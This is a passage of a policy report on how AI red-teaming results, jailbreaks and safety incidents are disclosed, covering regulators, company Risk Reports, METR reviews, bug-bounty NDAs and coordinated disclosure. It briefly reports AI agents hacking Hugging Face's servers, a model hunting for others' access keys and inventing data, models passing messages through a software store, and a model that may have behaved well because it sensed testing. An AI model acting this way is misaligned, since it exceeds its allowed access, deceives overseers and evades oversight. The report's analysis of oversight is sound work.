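The European regulator learns far more about a company's red teaming than either American state does. A developer in California must describe each redaction and justify it as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but doesn't routinely have to show it to anybody.

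GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that all three sets of rules build on the voluntary safety frameworks of the AI developers they regulate. This may explain why the laws mostly require a company to describe its own tests and don't set a standard that the tests must meet.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, verifies them and helps distribute patches. It deals with software flaws, so a jailbreak report wouldn't obviously belong there.

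The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for early government access to models. A developer can ask whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", which depends on how good the model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified benchmark. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements protect the developer, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

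Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reads this as part of the administration's preference for cooperation over regulation. But the clause limits only Section 3, and the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5.

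Outsiders can see little of how agencies have carried out the order, since the benchmark is classified and the access is confidential. Most of the public information comes from companies. Anthropic, for example, has promised to join the clearinghouse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI described its programme for outside assessors as fulfilling commitments under a "White House Accord". Outsiders can tell from such statements that companies are cooperating, but not what the government has found in its tests or whether any release has changed as a result.

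### What government testers publish

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published very specific test results. In September 2025, it reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The public has often learned of CAISI's findings about American products from the companies themselves. In 2025, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent, which together could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards also became public through Anthropic.

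Security justifies part of this difference, because a company needs time to fix a flaw before CAISI describes it. But CAISI also depends on American companies for early access to their models, while it can test DeepSeek's without the company's goodwill because anyone can download them. A company that announces a government test can also choose which sentences to quote.

UK AISI publishes more of its own results, but often without naming the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its specialists needed to break two leading systems, which it leaves unnamed. The public can see that safeguards are improving, but neither criminals looking for a target nor businesses looking for the safer product can tell which system was harder to break. AISI sometimes names a model, as when it reported that GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated network.

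### How regulators test banks

Financial regulators have a more developed system for handling secret test results. DORA, an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has applied since January 2025. Authorities choose which banks and other firms are important enough to need "threat-led" penetration tests. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. Red teamers then imitate those attackers against the live systems that run its critical functions, usually without warning the staff who defend them. The active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

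A firm must run this test at least every three years, though its authority can change the interval. Afterwards, the firm sends the authority a summary of the relevant findings, a plan for fixing them and documents showing that it ran the test properly. The authority then issues an attestation, which regulators in other EU countries can accept in place of another test.

An AI provider could use the same arrangement. It would agree on the scope with a regulator, hire qualified testers and keep the working attacks on its own premises. The regulator would read the summary, track the repairs and issue an attestation that the provider could show to customers in several countries.

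The attestation confirms only that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. Like a SOC 2 report, it isn't a guarantee of security, and a bank with 30 serious findings can receive an attestation as long as it followed the procedure. Testing every three years is also far too infrequent for a language-model platform. At OpenAI's recent pace of release, it would cover about one version in 16.

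DORA handles conflicts of interest well. The firm pays for its own test, which could tempt testers to go easy on it, but DORA sets standards for the testers' skill and reputation, and the authority supervises the process. Firms that use their own staff must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outside testers.

The regulation may also cover some AI platforms directly. If a bank relies on a language model for a critical function, the authority can expect the test to include the model's provider. A provider that serves many banks can arrange one pooled test for all of them.

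### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. It describes the evidence about catastrophic risks, the safeguards against them and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

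Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction, and it allows other grounds. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. The public version of the first report, from February 2026, lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "Appendix redacted". At least 200 employees read the full text, and any of them could object if the public version were misleading.

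An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can decide that the redactions are heavy enough.

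The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, under powers Anthropic added in April 2026. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the report's evidence and reasoning, and judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable without revealing the redacted material.

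The second report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long. It disclosed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested an outside review of the report, and he would like one at least next time.

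### What METR said about the redactions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has completed reviews of this kind. In March 2026, it published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly work against its developers or users. Anthropic wrote that report shortly before the Risk Reports began, but METR judged its redactions by the same four criteria that the current policy uses.

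Anthropic had removed five passages, citing intellectual property for four of them and public safety for the fifth. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic and do little to help the public understand the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

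METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning, including the possibility that the model had behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Information that had never been in the report mattered more than the redacted text. Anthropic privately answered over two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed the review. For example, METR learned that an automated check of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and that a published test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems. METR reported both facts but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included everything it shared privately. Unlike a redaction, an omission gives readers no sign that something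 is missing.

The second review was more critical. It covered one section of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability option on the most important question was "<50%", so employees who chose it could have meant anything from very unlikely to just under 50%.

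Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a no, and that it expected the company to correct the report. METR accepted the conclusion about the risk, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

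This is good evidence that a trusted reader can be useful, because the public could not have found the missing answer.

### OpenAI's safety incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI set itself targets for how quickly it publishes safety incidents. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other companies, have no such deadline. Legal or security obligations can also delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior leaders.

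OpenAI published descriptions of six incidents along with the targets. In one, a model that couldn't find the earnings data it needed searched public code for other people's access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally invented the data. In another, models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. The new targets would be a large improvement if OpenAI starts counting the time promptly, but they would achieve little if a case could wait for months before anyone classified it.

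These incidents concern models that misbehaved on their own. The procedure doesn't obviously cover a jailbreak that a red team has found, let alone the furniture shop's email leak.

### The dismissal of three researchers

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organization. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts.

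ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it could no longer trust the three researchers. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe what the researchers had done.

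Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

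The public can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A well-meaning employee can break a reasonable rule, but a company can also use a vague rule to remove a critic. METR may know more about its own conversations, but it may not know OpenAI's internal rules.

Whoever is right, the case could make outside review harder. Reviewers depend on employees to tell them which questions to ask, and employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about talking to them. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

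### What a trusted reader can vouch for

A company can't publish everything, so an outside reviewer whom the public trusts is supposed to read the rest and say whether it changes the conclusions drawn from what was published. METR's two reviews show that this can work, but the result depends on what the reviewer sees, who chose the reviewer and what the reviewer may publish.

The most basic limit is that the unredacted report contains only what the company knows and has decided to write down. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. METR's review of the February report left out the sections on chemical and biological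 weapons, so it would not have caught a problem with those filters. Even a reviewer who read those sections would have needed access to the company's systems to find a gap that the report didn't mention.

Outside reviewers' access to systems can be limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore didn't have to rely on the company's account alone, which was a real gain even though the investigation was short.

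OpenAI has since gone further. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced "embedded assessors" from four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

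Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

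The approved list would protect trade secrets, but the company under review would also learn from it which employees want to talk. That is a serious flaw so soon after the dismissals, and a confidential channel between employees and assessors would help.

Companies also have different amounts of control over what reviewers publish. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it did not do so or redact anything. METR says it wants to limit such control to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

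METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies approved which private evidence could appear in the report but had no editorial control. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Every outside review should include a statement like this, so that readers know whether the missing material matters without seeing it.

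Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least take into account anything the company refuses to provide.

It also matters how many reviewers the company has tried. Suppose that a product has an even chance of being adequately safe. A reviewer approves 90% of adequate products and 30% of inadequate ones. These numbers are invented. If the company hires one reviewer and publishes the result whatever it is, an approval raises the chance that the product is adequate from 50% to:

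0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose that the company secretly hires three reviewers and publishes one approval if it gets any. If the reviewers judge independently, an inadequate product has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of getting at least one approval. An adequate product will almost always get one. The published approval therefore raises the chance that the product is adequate to only about 60%, even though the review could be identical. The public needs to know about every review that a company starts, including those it never publishes.

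Payment creates a weaker version of the same problem, because a reviewer who depends on a company's money has a reason to be agreeable. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for its income. Reviewers can also depend on a company without taking a fee. OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of computing used in the Hugging Face investigation, and METR needs access from the same few companies for its next report. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey suggests that it can still criticize the companies it depends on, though outsiders can't know what a more independent reviewer would have written.

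DORA shows that a company can pay for a test as long as someone else sets the rules. An AI regulator could approve a list of reviewers, assign one to each company and require that the results be published. For now, companies mostly choose their own reviewers and decide how long those reviewers stay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

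Reviewers also have to agree to delays. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, which an attacker could use at once, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company's survey was badly designed, which attackers couldn't use.

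A careful reviewer can therefore vouch that the hidden passages don't contradict the public ones and that the evidence supports the conclusion, but can't promise that the company has noticed all its own mistakes. Two reviewers with different access would provide more assurance than one, especially if each could publish a disagreement.

### Leaks from regulators' files

Sharing a report with more readers also creates more places from which it can leak. California exempts incident reports and risk summaries from its public records law, and EU officials must protect the confidential information they receive. These rules keep journalists and competitors from obtaining the files by request, but they don't prevent hackers from stealing them.

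Hackers have broken into regulators' systems. In 2016, they stole unpublished company results from the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used them to make money. In January 2024, an attacker breached a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the attacker had taken any data, but it warned the plants that someone might have seen their files.

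The second case closely resembles a regulator's collection of red-team reports. A file of unfixed jailbreaks from every large AI developer would be more useful to an attacker than any one company's report, and a leak would harm all the developers at once.

Regulators can reduce the danger by collecting less. To decide whether a company tests its models properly, officials need to know the scope, methods, success rates and state of repairs, but they seldom need to keep a prompt that still works. They could read the most sensitive passages on the company's premises and take away only their notes. The random samples that the EU's Code requires are harder to handle, because one could be a working jailbreak. The AI Office could inspect that sample on site and not require a copy until the company has fixed the weakness.

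## What outside testers may disclose

Before they start work, METR and other outside reviewers usually agree with the company on what they may publish. A researcher who finds a jailbreak independently has no such agreement and must decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Software security mostly settled these questions years ago with coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately first and publishes it later, but AI companies have adopted only parts of this practice.

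### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how a case should go when only one company is involved:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the product.
2. The company checks the report and quickly acknowledges it.
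3. The company says how long a repair will take, and the researcher agrees to an embargo, a delay before anyone publishes.
4. The company writes the repair, which the researcher may test before its release.
5. Both publish on the agreed day, and users learn how to get the repair.

CERT/CC can step in when a company doesn't answer a researcher's report of a flaw, when the two disagree about it, or when the flaw affects several companies. It checks the report and may decline the case if the flaw is minor or staff are too busy. If it takes the case, it contacts the companies and normally plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to reach them. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own website, but the researcher still owns the information and can publish it at any time.

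CERT/CC normally discloses a reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that without responsible publication, researchers often feel they have to publish flaws themselves to force companies to act.

The guidance on very dangerous flaws conflicts. The policy says an especially serious threat will probably lead to earlier publication, but CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists severe impact as a reason to wait. The right choice probably depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw.

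Embargoes can also fail. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that failure becomes much more likely as more parties join, and suggests shorter embargoes for large cases. If each company independently had a 5% chance of leaking a flaw (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% with three companies (1 − 0.95³) and about 34% with eight.

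CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks this way. It notified OpenAI of one on December 16, 2024, and published a notice 45 days later, after OpenAI had mitigated it, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025).

A case with more companies went less smoothly. A coordinator can warn companies and set a publication date, but it can't make them answer. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two techniques that worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and several other chatbots. CERT/CC told five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, which gave the first five 50 days to prepare and X 17. According to the notice, various companies provided statements and changed their services, but it prints only one statement, in which DeepSeek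 called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw. It lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks in biology and require them to sign an NDA. In the GPT-5.5 round of OpenAI's bounty, the NDA covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. When OpenAI made the bounty permanent, it didn't specify what the new NDA covers.

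Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or any details of the classifiers or test questions. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA.

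| Programme | Who can report | What the tester may publish | Telling other affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty (GPT-5.5 terms) | Accepted applicants | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications | No exception stated |
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Only that the programme exists and that they take part | Apparently needs Anthropic's consent |
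| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Findings, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |

The terms in the last row come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. When Anthropic announced the programme, it confirmed that researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, but didn't mention an NDA or rules for publication. The account is plausible because Anthropic's ordinary security bounty had similar rules in May 2026. In those rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

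Under the ordinary bounty, Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no deadline for responding. If the cyber programme works the same way, Anthropic could delay publication by not replying.

Anthropic is stricter with other companies. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's software. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or sooner if a patch comes out. The limit for earlier reports is 90 days. If a software maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the case to an outside coordinator. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details.

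Anthropic could reply that jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws. This is a good reason for a longer deadline, but not for having no deadline.

### Where else a jailbreak can go

Anthropic has a public form that accepts universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* doesn't mention an NDA. It also gives an email address for jailbreak reports. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far, for biology at Anthropic, when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a biological or chemical jailbreak to a developer. But Anthropic doesn't say on the form's page whether a researcher will get a reply or may publish.

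Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent reports of harmful content elsewhere. Google might therefore accept a report of something like the furniture shop's email leak, but not of a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions.

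Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both reporting channels in Google's product, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for illegal content. Neither let them describe a method rather than a single bad answer, and Google didn't promise to act on either kind of report. SpaceXAI takes reports of model problems by email, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

CERT/CC advises companies to handle a report even if it falls outside a programme's scope, as long as they can fix the flaw. A company can reasonably refuse to pay for jailbreaks, but by this standard it should still have somebody read reports of them.

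### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument

In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that jailbreakers can either keep their findings secret indefinitely or post them on X, and that both options are bad. The bounty NDAs have no end date, and testers whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model can't be sure they're allowed to warn that competitor. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks in the essay why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

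They also object that companies grade the reports themselves. A company that likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing has a reason to reject borderline submissions. Anthropic's terms partly support this complaint, since the company uses an internal rubric and awards bounties at its "sole criteria and discretion".

The essay has less evidence that these terms drive good testers away. It relies on comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, where one user with relevant interests wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Nobody seems to have counted how many people decline to take part or how many jailbreaks go unreported as a result.

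Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Testers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Each company would publish its grading criteria and accept reports all year on many kinds of harm. Ideally, testers could appeal grading decisions to an independent expert.

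In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to do this for the whole industry. It would check who is submitting reports, grade the reports by one standard and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay a bounty from a fund the companies finance. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

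Both authors work in the field they describe and could benefit from these changes. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and has had a report ignored. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and the EU's AI Office, so it might well get work from a clearinghouse. They also know about the problem from this experience, and the NDA terms they quote are on the companies' own pages, where anyone can check them. Their claim that companies play down severity deserves more caution, because the essay doesn't describe a disputed case that a reader could check.

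### Dangerous outputs and embarrassing facts

Companies rarely explain their NDAs in detail. Anthropic says its NDA exists "to protect Program confidentiality", which is circular. It said it invited only selected testers to an earlier round so that it could give them timely feedback (Anthropic, 2025). That explains why it limited the number of testers, but not why it would ban them from publishing.

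There are better reasons for secrecy, especially in biology and chemistry. A tester who proves that a universal jailbreak works ends up with pages of answers about weapons. Retraining a classifier may stop the model from producing those answers again, but the tester still has copies. The test questions are also sensitive because they show which steps experts consider hard or important. Even the jailbreak prompt may be dangerous after the fix if it contains technical details or still works on another company's model. The NDA should protect all of this material for as long as it remains dangerous, which could be indefinitely.

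But the clauses on findings and resolved jailbreaks seem to forbid testers from publishing even a statement such as "A tester found a universal biology jailbreak in this model in March, and the company fixed it after 19 days." Customers and regulators would learn from this statement that the safeguards failed, how badly and for how long. Forbidding it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because it contains no prompt, question or answer.

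In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who hears that a particular feature has a flaw can often find it. This is a good reason to wait for the fix before disclosing a flaw, and to leave out the feature and the type of attack if variations might still work. It is a weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak exists, since attackers already expect new models to have some. After the government restricted Fable 5, 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model. Attackers learn very little from that number, and customers don't learn much either unless they know how severe the jailbreaks are.

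### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who never signs an NDA may still fear a lawsuit, because trying to get harmful outputs usually breaks the company's usage policy. Security researchers often rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work. Anthropic's security bounty includes one, but Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. Jailbreaks are outside that bounty's scope, so the safe harbour may not cover the people who find them. A company's safe harbour also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

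In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre describe how their research community argued first for legal protection and then for better ways to report flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security flaws. Participants at a 2024 workshop called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

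Longpre and colleagues developed these ideas in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne supported the paper and stronger legal protection for researchers. HackerOne runs bounties for Anthropic, so it also has a commercial interest in more disclosure programmes.

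### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, a free tool for sending one report to many organizations. Before building it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

Longpre and colleagues count eight of the 12 systems as coordinating with other organizations, including programmes at all three AI companies. But they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their policies allow it and the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

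A FLARE-AI report has only six required fields. The reporter indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it, and the remaining questions depend on those answers. The reporter can then download the report or choose who should receive it from a list of developers, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for hackers to steal. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead.

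One of FLARE-AI's routes leads to CERT/CC, whose staff can check the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This route is the closest thing so far to the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, though it can't force any company to respond.

There is very little evidence of FLARE-AI's use. At its launch on July 1, 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. During development, security researchers tested early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found before, and the designers fixed problems in the form, such as unclear terms. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

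### Sharing between companies

AI companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry group, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary.

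The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which has helped them improve their safeguards. This is better evidence of use than there is for FLARE-AI, but it comes from the group itself. To judge this claim, outsiders would need to know how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly, and whether the recipients fixed anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for the extent of sharing to be public.

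The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI are not on that list, so an agreement among the six would not have covered them, although CERT/CC's 2025 notice named the products of all three as vulnerable.

Companies may share less if they expect their reports to become public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses value when participants fear exposure. It also says companies may voluntarily tell governments about early findings from their own red teaming, and calls for clearer protections to encourage this. These concerns are reasonable for an unfixed jailbreak, but they don't rule out publishing yearly totals.

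### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from companies A, B and C. The tester could join A's bounty program and sign a permanent NDA, or take the jailbreak to a coordinator that agrees to an embargo of, say, 90 days.

| Day | Permanent NDA with A | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester reports the jailbreak to A | The tester reports the jailbreak to the coordinator |
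| 5 | A confirms that it works | The coordinator confirms that it works and tells A, B and C |
| 25 | A fixes its model but doesn't let the tester tell B and C | A fixes its model |
| 45 | B and C still don't know | B fixes its model, but C hasn't replied |
| 90 | Nothing becomes public | The coordinator publishes the severity and says that C has no fix |
| 100 | B and C still don't know | C fixes its model |
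| 170 | B discovers the jailbreak in its logs and fixes its model | |
| 300 | C replaces its model, which happens to stop the jailbreak | |

Under the NDA, the three models are vulnerable for 25, 170 and 300 days, or 495 in total. Under the embargo, they are vulnerable for 25, 45 and 100 days, or 170 in total. C's customers also learn about the problem on day 90 under the embargo, but never find out under the NDA.

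Most of the difference arises because A doesn't tell B and C about the jailbreak. Suppose A shares it with them on day 25, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and each fixes it 40 days later. The total under the NDA falls to 25 + 65 + 65, or 155 days, slightly less than under the embargo. The NDA would then do little harm to security, though the public would still learn nothing. But this outcome depends on A choosing to share, C belonging to the group, and C acting without public pressure.

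The embargo has its own danger, because attackers know that C's model is vulnerable during the ten days between publication and C's fix. For a biological jailbreak, the coordinator should leave the prompt and the type of attack out of the publication, and warn the government about C's vulnerability well before day 90. The coordinator could also give C more time if C were working on a fix, but waiting for a company that doesn't answer could leave the jailbreak usable indefinitely.

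A tester who goes to a coordinator first may also have to give up a bounty, which at OpenAI is up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. Testers will continue to have a financial reason to choose the NDA unless bounty programs start allowing them to warn other companies.
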